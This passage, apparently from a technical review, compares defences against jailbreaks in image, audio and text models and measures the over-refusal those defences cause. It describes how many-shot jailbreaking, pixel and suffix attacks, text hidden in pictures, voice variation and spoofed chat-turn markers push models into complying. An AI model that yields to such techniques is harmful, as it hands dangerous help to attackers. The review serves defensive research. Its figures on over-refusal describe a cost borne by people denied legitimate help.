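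To preserve usefulness, SafeMLLM also trains the model in each update to answer four harmless questions about pictures. It fine-tunes the projection layer and the language model with LoRA and keeps the vision encoder frozen. Training uses 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless picture-question pairs, and takes about four hours on one GPU.

The next table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA. ImgJP and VAA can change pixels by any amount, while GCG and AutoDAN add text. MM-SafetyBench combines a harmless-sounding request with a generated picture and a few written keywords. VLGuard is an earlier defence that fine-tunes the model on harmful pictures and questions paired with safe answers.

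| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (pixels) | 67.0 | 62.0 | 44.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| VAA (pixels) | 48.8 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG (text) | 63.0 | 52.5 | 39.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 82.5 | 71.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| FigStep (text in a picture) | 43.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench (picture and text) | 25.3 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

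Yin and colleagues also trained two versions each of the older multimodal models MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Across all six models, SafeMLLM's average attack success rate was at most 1.5% for every attack, and its worst single result was 6%. This is strong evidence that SafeMLLM resists known attacks, especially because the pixel attacks and GCG used the defended model's own gradients. An adaptive attack designed specifically against SafeMLLM might succeed more often.

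The comparison term mattered more for some models than others. Without it, ImgJP succeeded on 23% of requests against MiniGPT-4 and 18% against InstructBLIP, both with 13 billion parameters, but still on none against LLaVA. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that LLaVA's language model had already received. In such models, SafeMLLM may partly restore refusals they had already learned rather than teach new ones.

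### E²AT

E²AT uses real adversarial pictures. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) first released it as ProEAT in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. They pair harmful questions with photographs, change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and run 20 rounds of GCG to find text to add to the question. They then train both the projection layer and the language model to refuse these altered inputs.

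The method also trains the projection layer F to give similar vectors for an attacked picture x_a and the clean picture x, by minimising

$$\lVert F(x_a)-F(x)\rVert^2$$

This resembles FARE, which hardens the encoder, but FARE compares the new vectors with those from a frozen copy of the original encoder. Without that fixed reference, a projection layer could reduce the loss to zero by giving every picture the same vectors. The accompanying training on ordinary conversations has to prevent that collapse.

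To balance safety and usefulness, Lu and colleagues track a moving average of the loss on ordinary conversations, M_n, and another of the loss on attacks, M_a. The weight on ordinary conversations is

$$w_n=\frac{M_n}{M_n+M_a}$$

and the rest goes to attacks. If the averages are 0.5 for conversations and 1.5 for attacks, attacks get 75% of the weight. Once the model refuses reliably and M_a falls to 0.1, conversations get 83%. Training thus shifts towards whichever goal has the higher loss, within limits that stop either weight from becoming too small.

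A further term compares both losses with those of a reference model. It is meant to keep the trained model's behaviour close to the reference, but the published formula probably doesn't achieve this. The formula subtracts the reference model's losses, which are constants if that model is fixed, so they don't affect the gradient. In that case, the term only makes each update larger.

Lu and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B on JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of text and image jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The robust encoder is an adversarially trained version of CLIP.

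| Attack | No defence | Robust encoder | VLGuard | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: logic | 64 | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| Text: persuasion | 25 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Text: templates | 69 | 64 | 50 | 8 |
| FigStep (text in a picture) | 36 | 34 | 0 | 18 |
| Pictures related to the request | 32 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The average over the five attacks fell from 45.2% to 5.4%. It fell from 26.6% to 0.2% for Bunny, a smaller multimodal model, and from 43.4% to 6.8% for mPLUG-Owl2, which is about the same size as LLaVA.

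The results are fairly consistent for text attacks but not for picture attacks. Two other tables in the paper report on what looks like the same LLaVA model, with the same pixel budget and the same 57.7% accuracy on ordinary questions. Depending on the table, FigStep succeeds 18%, 7% or 4% of the time, and pictures related to the request succeed 0%, 27% or 16%. ProEAT clearly helps against FigStep in all three tables, but its protection against related pictures could be anywhere from slight to complete.

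### What the usefulness tests can detect

The first usefulness test of SafeMLLM had 100 harmless questions about pictures, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 10. This was enough to detect a severe drop in usefulness when Yin and colleagues left harmless questions out of training. InstructBLIP-13B scored 1.97 instead of 7.34 because it refused nearly everything. Models trained this way refused to say how many sinks a bathroom had or why a street might be named after the singer Mel Tormé.

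Milder over-refusal would be hard to detect. A refusal scores about 1 and LLaVA-13B averaged 7.45, so refusing 5% of the questions would lower its average by only 0.3. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, chance alone typically moves an average over 100 questions by 0.2. Counting refusals directly would also be imprecise, because a model that refuses 3% of such questions has about a 5% chance of answering all 100.

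The questions also came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, though without overlap, so they are a weak test of how the models handle unfamiliar requests. MM-Vet, the second test, is a better check because it comes from a different source. Its 217 questions test skills such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. After training with SafeMLLM, the total score rose for five of the six models and fell by 0.7 points for the other, InstructBLIP-7B.

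The total score can hide large changes in individual skills, though. InstructBLIP-7B's score for reading text in pictures fell from 22.6 to 13.5, while its score for generating language rose from 17.6 to 26.3. The rise may not mean the model became more capable. GPT-4 wrote the harmless answers used in training and a version of GPT-4 graded MM-Vet, so the models may have learned a style that the grader scores higher.

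Lu and colleagues report that ProEAT lowers clean accuracy by only 1%. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA, but fell from 55.4% to 54.7% for Bunny and from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2. The average loss is below one point only because LLaVA's gain offsets mPLUG-Owl2's loss.

Bunny's result also seems to combine figures from different stages of training:

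| Passes through the training data | Average attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 52.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 51.3 |

The main results list an attack success rate of 0.2% and an accuracy of 54.7% for Bunny, but no single row of results has both. The version with the near-zero attack success rate lost at least 2.7 points of accuracy, so the trade-off is worse than these two figures imply.

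The test is probably too noisy to measure a one-point loss. Halving the pixel budget used in LLaVA's training lowered accuracy by about five points, but so did doubling it, and it is hard to see why both would. PAT, a defence that only adds protective text to the prompt, raised LLaVA's accuracy from 54.5% to 60.7%.

Neither group used a test like XSTest, which revealed most of the over-refusal in text models trained with MixAT. They also didn't test whether the trained models could still learn from examples in the prompt or through further fine-tuning. The results therefore rule out a general collapse in usefulness but provide almost no evidence about whether the models can still adapt in these ways.

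### Safety fine-tuning and superficial cues

Ordinary safety fine-tuning, such as VLGuard (Zong et al., 2024), is simpler because it has no inner search. In both sets of experiments above, VLGuard stopped nearly all attacks that put readable harmful content into a picture, but it did much less against computed attacks. After VLGuard, ImgJP's success rate rose from 75% to 88% against LLaVA-7B, although it fell from 59% to 36% against LLaVA-13B.

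This pattern suggests that the model learned to recognise the kind of harmful request in its training data but did not become harder to manipulate in general. *Safety Mirage*, a later study, argues that such fine-tuning can teach a model to associate superficial features of a question's wording with refusal. An attacker can then avoid refusal by changing the wording slightly, and the model refuses harmless questions that contain the same cue.

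R2D2 had a similar flaw, since it refused blunt commands but answered polite ones. Adversarial training doesn't automatically prevent such shortcuts, because the model still learns from harmful requests and refusals, and may rely on any feature that distinguishes those requests from the harmless examples. Searching for attacks during training only rules out shortcuts that those attacks can defeat.

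One remedy for over-refusal is to vary the wording of the refusals used in training. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA to answer every attack with the same sentence, it also gave that sentence in reply to legitimate questions, and its accuracy was 50.5%. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, its accuracy was 57.7%. The fixed sentence gave better protection, however, with no successful FigStep attacks, compared with 18% for the varied refusals. Accuracy on this test is noisy, but the difference is probably not just chance, given that it is seven points and that the model visibly refused legitimate questions.

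SafeMLLM also uses varied refusals, and its harmless training examples help keep the model from refusing everything. But most of those examples don't resemble harmful requests. A question about sinks does little to help the model distinguish explaining how a lock works from helping a burglar. Harmless examples that share words or pictures with the harmful ones would be more useful for this.

*Safety Mirage* instead proposes machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from the model rather than teach it when to refuse. The model then has less need to detect a harmful request from its wording. But much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. For example, a pharmacist may need the same facts about overdoses that a poisoner would want. Unlearning could therefore replace some unnecessary refusals with missing or wrong answers, which would not show up in a count of refusals.

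VLGuard's effect on usefulness is less clear. Lu and colleagues say it damages the link between vision and language, but they leave it out of their table of accuracy scores. In Yin and colleagues' tests on MM-Vet, VLGuard lowered the total score from 32.2 to 30.1 for LLaVA-7B and from 36.0 to 32.9 for LLaVA-13B. SafeMLLM raised both scores slightly.

### Protection in a modality absent from training

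Training against attacks in one kind of input can also protect against attacks in another, because the vectors from text, pictures and sound all pass through the same language model. The protection may apply to any kind of input if the language model learns to recognise harmful intent, but it should not extend to other kinds if the model learns only to resist a certain pattern in the input it was trained on.

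CAT provides some evidence that training on text can also protect against attacks that use pictures. Yin and colleagues applied it to the language part of each of the six multimodal models, using no pictures, and then reconnected the vision encoder. On average, ImgJP's success rate fell from 64% to 20% and FigStep's from 35% to 19%. The effect varied widely between models. FigStep's success rate fell from 34% to 2% against InstructBLIP-7B but rose from 22% to 28% against the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4.

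SafeMLLM's success also supports the idea, since it never trains on adversarial pictures. Its artificial embeddings may work because ImgJP, too, acts on the language model through vectors that come before the request. When Yin and colleagues trained InstructBLIP-13B with only the embeddings after the request, ImgJP still succeeded 23% of the time. That is far below its 85% success rate against the undefended model, but it shows that the position of the perturbation matters.

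Protection can also spread from pictures to text. Lu and colleagues trained Bunny for one pass with only one kind of attack at a time:

| Training | Logic | Persuasion | Templates | FigStep | Related pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 7 | 46 | 42 | 15 | 55.4 |
| Text attacks only | 40 | 23 | 45 | 14 | 14 | 49.6 |
| Picture attacks only | 0 | 15 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 51.3 |

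The first three attack columns are text jailbreaks. Training on altered pictures protected Bunny well against two of them, while training on text attacks protected it against none. This may be because ten rounds of GCG find only weak attacks, while a similar number of steps on pixels finds strong ones. Training on strong attacks in another modality may protect a model better than training on weak attacks in the same one. But each result comes from a single training run, and the paper has other inconsistencies, so it is unwise to rely on the exact differences.

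Protection didn't spread in this way when only the encoder was trained. As the earlier table shows, a robust encoder left LLaVA about as vulnerable to text jailbreaks as before, unsurprisingly, since a typed request never passes through the encoder. FigStep also remained almost as successful as before.

None of these experiments included sound, and Yin and colleagues warn that SafeMLLM may not work against attacks through audio or video.

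### Speech and the cost of refusing

An audio language model takes speech directly, so its safeguards have to handle different voices as well as different words. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) review the attacks and defences and test some of them on ten open models. They cite evidence that jailbreaks written as text often still work when spoken, including *The Alignment Curse* (2026), a study of omni-models, which handle text, pictures and sound together.

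The review covers several defences that train the model itself. One uses adversarial training on synthetic speech. Another, SEA, creates artificial embeddings that imitate harmful input, so it needs no real recordings, an approach close to SafeMLLM's. Feng and colleagues tested neither defence. They tested two that leave the model's weights unchanged: VoiceShield, a separate classifier that blocks harmful speech before it reaches the model, and the defensive prompt, which gives the model written safety instructions.

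They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into speech. The table gives average attack success rates over the ten models and the average time per attack without a defence, including preparation and judging. In the two attacks with 20 versions, the attacker tries up to 20 recordings and needs only one to work.

| Attack | No defence (%) | VoiceShield (%) | Defensive prompt (%) | Time (seconds) |
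|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Spoken jailbreak | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Fictional framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| 20 versions of the voice | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 | 74.8 |
| 20 versions of the recording | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 | 58.5 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | *17.1* | *30.7* | *46.1* | |

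VoiceShield works well against openly harmful speech but barely affects attacks that change the speaker's accent, emotion, age or language. Changing the voice was also much more effective than processing the recording, for example by adding noise or altering its speed, with 20 attempts allowed for each attack. An audio model's safeguards therefore depend on more than the exact words.

The high success rate is also partly due to the number of attempts. An attack that works 3% of the time has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A service could make this attack much less practical by limiting repeated attempts. Fictional framing takes just one attempt and a sixth of the time, so it may be the more serious everyday threat.

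Both defences make the models refuse many more harmless requests. The defensive prompt looks much safer, but with it the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Feng and colleagues describe VoiceShield as more precise because it causes fewer of these refusals, but it also prevents fewer attacks, and the trade-off is about equally poor for both. Averaged over the six kinds of harmful request, VoiceShield lowers attack success by 8.0 percentage points and raises refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 points, or 1.7 points for each point of protection. The ratio for the defensive prompt is 1.6.

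Computing time is a smaller concern. VoiceShield takes only 0.14 seconds per request, and blocking a request saves time because the model doesn't have to answer it. The defensive prompt also saves time, but mostly because it makes refusals and answers shorter, so a faster response doesn't mean a better defence.

### Separating a guardrail's refusals from the model's

VoiceShield is a guardrail, a separate component that checks requests before the model sees them. When a system with a guardrail refuses a request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model itself refused. Most evaluations attribute both kinds of refusal to the guardrail.

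*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Anyone who runs the test can easily separate guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers. The tester can count those messages, then count the model's refusals among the remaining responses.

They sent the same 100 harmful requests in different forms to a system with a text guardrail. When the requests appeared only in pictures, the guardrail blocked none of them, so every refusal came from the model. When the requests were disguised and sent as text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail was responsible for 41% to 45% of those refusals.

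Its share rose to 99% when the testers let it read the original request behind the disguise. A real guardrail would not have that request, because an attacker would not supply it. Yet Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in several published testing programs, which store the request in a single field and so can't distinguish the text an attacker sent from the request it disguises. This mistake can make a defence look much more effective than it is. ECSO, which uses a caption of the picture to recheck the model's answer, seemed in one case to cut attack success by 63 points. When it was given only the text that an attacker would really send, the reduction was 3 points, which could be chance.

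The distinction matters most when a developer moves a guardrail to another model. When harmful requests were shown in pictures, InternVL3-8B with a text guardrail refused 91 of 100, but the model made all 91 refusals itself, so the guardrail only appeared to work. Pixtral-12B usually answers such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail and about 60% of the time with either of two text guardrails. A guardrail that could read pictures lowered the rate to 2%.

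The text guardrails never received the pictures, so they blocked none of the requests shown in them, harmful or harmless. A low rate of over-refusal would therefore have been misleading. On typed requests, the guardrail that caught all 100 harmful ones also refused about 78% of the harmless requests chosen to look harmful and about 13% of the ordinary harmless ones. These rates are inferred from the gaps between its block rates for harmful and harmless requests, which were 22 and 87 percentage points.

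Zhang and colleagues point out that a guardrail's share of the refusals is not the same as its effect on safety. If a guardrail blocks 30 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 40 of the rest, the guardrail produced 30 of the 70 refusals. But if the model alone would have refused 60, the guardrail added only 10. To measure this effect, a tester also has to run the model without the guardrail.

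The same comparison works for harmless requests. In Feng and colleagues' tests, VoiceShield caused about 13.6 points of the over-refusal, and the audio models caused the rest. SafeMLLM and E²AT change the model itself, so they have no separate guardrail whose refusals can be counted. For them, the only way to separate new refusals from old ones is to give the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after training.

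## Resisting harmful examples in the prompt without losing useful ones

None of the studies of text, image or speech defences tested whether a defended model could still learn from examples in its prompt. Defences against many-shot jailbreaking need that test because the attack works through in-context learning. The attacker writes dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the request they want answered. A defence that stops the model from learning patterns in its prompt would also stop the shop from teaching it the "blue" and "green" scheme.

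Results so far are encouraging for one small model. After fine-tuning, it resisted attacks of about the same length as those in its training data and learned a simple new task as well as before. Another defence, which takes less compute, adds one refused request to the end of the prompt. It also did well in its developers' tests, but these did not cover learning from harmless examples.

### How the attack grows with the number of examples

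In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on several commercial and open models. When asked for deceptive content, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time after one example, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205.

They also measured the negative log-likelihood of a particular harmful answer, which is 4.6 if the model gives that answer a probability of 1% and 0.7 if the probability is 50%. This measure can show an attack getting stronger before it ever succeeds. With n examples in the prompt, it follows a power law:

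$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

If K is zero, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height, or intercept, which reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is before the examples have had much effect. The exponent α sets how steeply the line falls, which reflects how quickly the model learns from the examples.

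A defence can change either C or the slope α, but the slope matters more against long attacks. If an attack succeeds once the negative log-likelihood falls to some level L, it needs (C/L)^(1/α) examples. When C/L is 4 and α is 0.5, that is 16 examples. Doubling C raises the number to 64, which a long prompt can easily hold. Keeping the original C and cutting α to 0.05 raises it to about a trillion.

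Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia and common-sense questions. Larger models also tended to learn faster from the harmful examples. Both findings suggest that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, but they don't prove it, because different processes can produce similar curves. If the mechanism is shared, it may be difficult to weaken one without weakening the other.

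*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes learning from examples in the prompt as inference. The model starts with some probability for each task it might be facing, and each example shifts those probabilities. Suppose every harmful example is twice as likely under "comply with everything" as under "behave as usual". If the odds of "comply with everything" start at 1 to 1,000, ten examples make them about even. Lowering the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000 only raises the number of examples needed to about twenty.

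Arora and colleagues fitted this model to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still produced it. Their formula fits real models about as well as a power law does, and they don't claim to have proved that language models reason this way.

### The first attempts at fine-tuning

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers to attacks of up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks of up to 30. The intercept rose but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar attacks had the same result. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that fine-tuning only increased the number of examples the jailbreak needed to work. A shorter limit on prompts would prevent the jailbreak completely, but would also take away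 the benefits of long prompts.

The slope for harmless examples did fall to about zero after enough supervised fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to give harmless answers and so had nothing more to learn from examples of them, rather than that it had lost the ability to learn in context. They would have had to test it on a task it didn't already know to find out whether it could still learn from examples.

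### Fine-tuning on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, where they combined fine-tuning with a change to how the model receives its input. Panickssery also worked on the earlier study.

An attacker who can type the turn markers from the model's chat template can make invented exchanges look like earlier turns in the conversation. A service can prevent this by removing the markers from anything a user sends. The attacker then has to use improvised labels, such as "(Assistant)", inside a single user message.

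Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 65 invented exchanges, half with the real markers and half with improvised labels. In some attacks, the invented assistant answered harmful questions, and in others it insulted users who had asked harmless questions. Each attack ended with the behaviour the model should learn, either a refusal or a polite answer. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and a few number-continuation tasks, to preserve its in-context learning.

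They then attacked the model with 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions. Two language models judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the percentage judged appropriate, averaged over the two judges. The second and third sets of harmful questions came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery did not use in training.

| Attack | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
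|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Removing the markers alone stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful questions, but the model still insulted users most of the time. Fine-tuning worked against all four sets. It also helped against short attacks. Before fine-tuning, only four insulting examples had made 42% of the model's answers inappropriate.

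Fine-tuning also changed the slopes on Ackerman and Panickssery's graphs, where a negative slope means that more examples make the harmful answer more likely. For insults, fine-tuning raised the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, and removing the markers as well raised it to 0.005. Fine-tuning also made the slope slightly positive for the second and third sets of harmful questions. For the first set, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning, half as steep as the −0.022 from removing the markers without fine-tuning.

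That remaining slope matters because longer attacks could still work. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks from the first set would begin to succeed against the fine-tuned model at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this too long for the model, whose limit they give as 8,192 tokens. But Meta's stated limit for Llama 3.1 is 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a 32,000-token prompt.

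### Why the two studies disagree about the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to the improvised labels in their training data. Without those labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that removing the markers worked partly because Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to recognise unfamiliar labels as turns in a conversation. Larger models may recognise them more easily. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels in attacks on Claude 2.0, the slope stayed about the same and the attacks seemed to become more effective.

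The length of the attacks may be just as important. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks containing at most ten examples and tested on attacks containing up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as any they tested, so their model may have learned to resist harmful patterns in general, or only patterns of a familiar length. Testing it on attacks containing several hundred examples would help show which.

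Ackerman and Panickssery doubt that the slope would turn downwards in longer attacks, because Anil and colleagues saw no such change in larger models over hundreds of examples. But those models had not been fine-tuned in this way, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a model whose slope the fine-tuning had changed. Developers could also train on longer attacks, as Ackerman and Panickssery suggest, though that would cost more.

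### Whether the model could still learn

Ackerman and Panickssery tested in-context learning with a parity task. Each example has a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 words, each either "even" or "odd". In the earlier study that introduced the task, each word shows whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, so the row 1, 0, 1, 1 would give "odd, odd, even, odd". The prompt contains no instructions, so the model has to work out the rule from 1 to 64 examples.

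This makes it a reasonable test of in-context learning, because a model that ignored its examples would have no basis for handling the digits. The researchers had also already found that performance improved with more examples, up to a point. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original, so it had not learned to ignore everything in a long prompt.

One such task can't show that the model learns equally well from all harmless examples. The model's training included number sequences, so the test may have measured an ability that the training specifically protected. The attacks in the training data resembled conversations and contradicted what the model had learned during safety training, so the model is most likely to mistakenly resist harmless examples that do the same. The task didn't test such examples, because a row of digits doesn't resemble a conversation and the words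 "even" and "odd" don't contradict anything learned during safety training.

The researchers' failed experiments also suggest that the two kinds of learning are hard to separate. They tried adding vectors to the model's internal activity to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. The vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disrupted normal learning from the prompt. Fine-tuning avoided this problem, at least on the parity task.

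It did not increase over-refusal either. Ackerman and Panickssery gave both models 200 harmless requests from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones, and the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of them. It refused about as many of 200 harmful requests as before. This is a much better result than that of MixAT, which made Llama3-8B refuse most of the harmless requests in XSTest, but the studies used different tests and defended against different attacks.

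The results for ordinary conversation are less clear. The average MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. This drop could be due to chance, but the confidence interval includes a loss of about half a point. When the judges compared the two models' answers in long, ordinary conversations, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges rated answers one at a time, the fine-tuned model's were not significantly less appropriate than the original's. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations would fix this.

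### SafeEnd

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds a short exchange after the user's request, in which someone asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses. The same exchange goes into every prompt, so a developer can use it with models available only through an online service.

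Chen and colleagues base the method on an account of in-context learning as a temporary change in weights. Suppose one layer multiplies its input A by the weights W, and the examples in the prompt change that input by ΔA. The layer would give the same output if the input stayed at A and the weights changed instead:

$$W(A+\Delta A)=(W+\Delta W)A,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{(W\Delta A)A^\top}{\lVert A\rVert^2}$$

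With single numbers, if W is 2, A is 3 and ΔA is 1, the left side is 8. The formula gives ΔW as 2/3, so W + ΔW is 2⅔, and multiplying that by 3 also gives 8. The examples affect the output as if they had changed the stored weights, even though those weights stay the same.

Chen and colleagues argue that harmful examples act like fine-tuning on harmful data, and that the refusal pushes the model back. They found that adding harmful examples gradually moved a harmful request's internal representation towards the region for harmless ones. But the equation above holds for any change in the input, so it doesn't show that the implied change in weights resembles fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues derive the resemblance by defining the new activity as the result of a training step, which assumes much of what they want to prove.

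The effect of the refusal's position also fits their account poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end. Their approximate formula adds up the effects of the examples regardless of order, so it can't explain this difference. In models like Llama, later tokens can't change the representations of earlier ones, so a refusal placed after the request can't move the request's representation back. It must affect the answer in some other way, perhaps because the model gives more weight to the most recent text.

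Anil and colleagues had earlier found a similar result. Placing refusals before a 205-example attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while written warnings before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2%.

SafeEnd's safety results are strong. The table gives attack success rates for many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench. Chen and colleagues tested MUSE, a defence that fine-tunes the model, only on the two open models.

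| Model | No defence (%) | MUSE (%) | SafeEnd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | not tested | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | not tested | 4.2 |

SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to zero on all four models. Chen and colleagues say that the main results use 32 examples, but elsewhere they report the same 63.5% for Llama at 64 examples and only 22.0% for Qwen at 32, so the length of the attacks behind the table is unclear. Attack success rates with SafeEnd stayed low at every length from 32 to 256 examples. Chen and colleagues recommend more tests with adaptive attackers, who might, for instance, tell the model to disregard the final exchange.

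SafeEnd's reported side effects are small. It lowered Llama's average over seven usefulness tests from 33.9 to 33.6, while MUSE lowered it to 32.1. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2% with SafeEnd and to 28.0% with MUSE. SafeEnd needed no training and added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples, while MUSE took 4.2 hours to train.

However, none of the reported tests measures how well the model learns a new task from harmless examples. Two use long documents, but finding information in a document is different from learning a rule. If one refusal can cancel the effect of 256 harmful examples, it might also weaken the effect of ten useful ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the exchange works by triggering a strong tendency to refuse that the model already has from safety training. If so, it may not stop the model from learning the shop's colour scheme, but they would need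 to test that.

### Harmful patterns and unusual ones

A theatre company writing a comedy about a rude innkeeper might give a model 48 exchanges in which a guest asks a polite question and the innkeeper replies with an insult, then ask for the innkeeper's next line. This prompt has almost exactly the same form as Ackerman and Panickssery's insult attacks, which they used to train their model to end such a sequence politely. Their fine-tuned model might therefore write a courteous innkeeper, which would be safe but useless to the company.

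More examples won't help the model tell a comedy from an attack if the exchanges are equally likely in both, because, in Arora and colleagues' terms, each one leaves the odds between the two unchanged. The model needs other information, such as a sentence saying that the exchanges are from a play. An attacker can write that sentence too, but in this case a mistake would only produce an insult that the user asked for. Calling instructions for a weapon fiction would not make them safe. A good defence therefore has to account for how harmful the next answer would be as well as the pattern of the examples.

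The shop's colour scheme is an easier case. It is unusual, but following it could not hurt anyone, so a defended model should do so.

Researchers could test this by giving the original and defended models 1 to 48 examples of the colour scheme and of the innkeeper's exchanges, both formatted as conversations. If the defended model needs more examples to learn the colour scheme, the defence has weakened in-context learning of harmless patterns too. If it learns the scheme from as few examples as the original but makes the innkeeper polite, the loss is probably confined to patterns that resemble the attacks.

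## Keeping safeguards while fine-tuning on a series of new tasks

Unlike examples in a prompt, fine-tuning has lasting effects, which can build up over several rounds. The law firm might teach a model its contract format one year, German summaries the next and tax questions after that. Each round can weaken the model's refusals, even if the data contain nothing harmful. Developers can largely prevent this by mixing a few hundred safety examples into each round, and the model still learns the new tasks about as well. However, the version that prevents the most harmful answers also makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. The main experiments test only plain harmful requests, so it is unclear whether models that keep their refusals can also resist jailbreaks.

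### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that a chat model can start complying with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) cite a replication by Fraser and colleagues on the Mistral-7B family. They also cite Ung and colleagues, who found that safety suffers less when a new task comes before safety training than when it comes after, as it does when someone fine-tunes a finished chat model.

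In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues offered the explanation that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't" goes on to refuse, but one that begins with "Sure" will probably comply, because safety training has done little to change how it continues from there. Suppose a model begins without a refusal on 2% of harmful requests and gives a harmful answer in 90% of those cases, so its attack success rate is 1.8%. If fine-tuning teaches it to start answering straight away, and the 2% becomes 40%, the attack success rate rises to 36%, even though the 90% hasn't changed.

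How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards depends heavily on the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned each copy of it on a different harmless task. Harmful requests then succeeded 66.0% of the time for the copy trained on school mathematics, 46.4% for the one trained on Python code, and 6.2% for the one trained to label film reviews as positive or negative.

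Some examples within a dataset also do more damage than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example pushes on the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples from a general collection of instructions. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% when they chose those closest to the median gradient. Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of the base model, before instruction and safety training.

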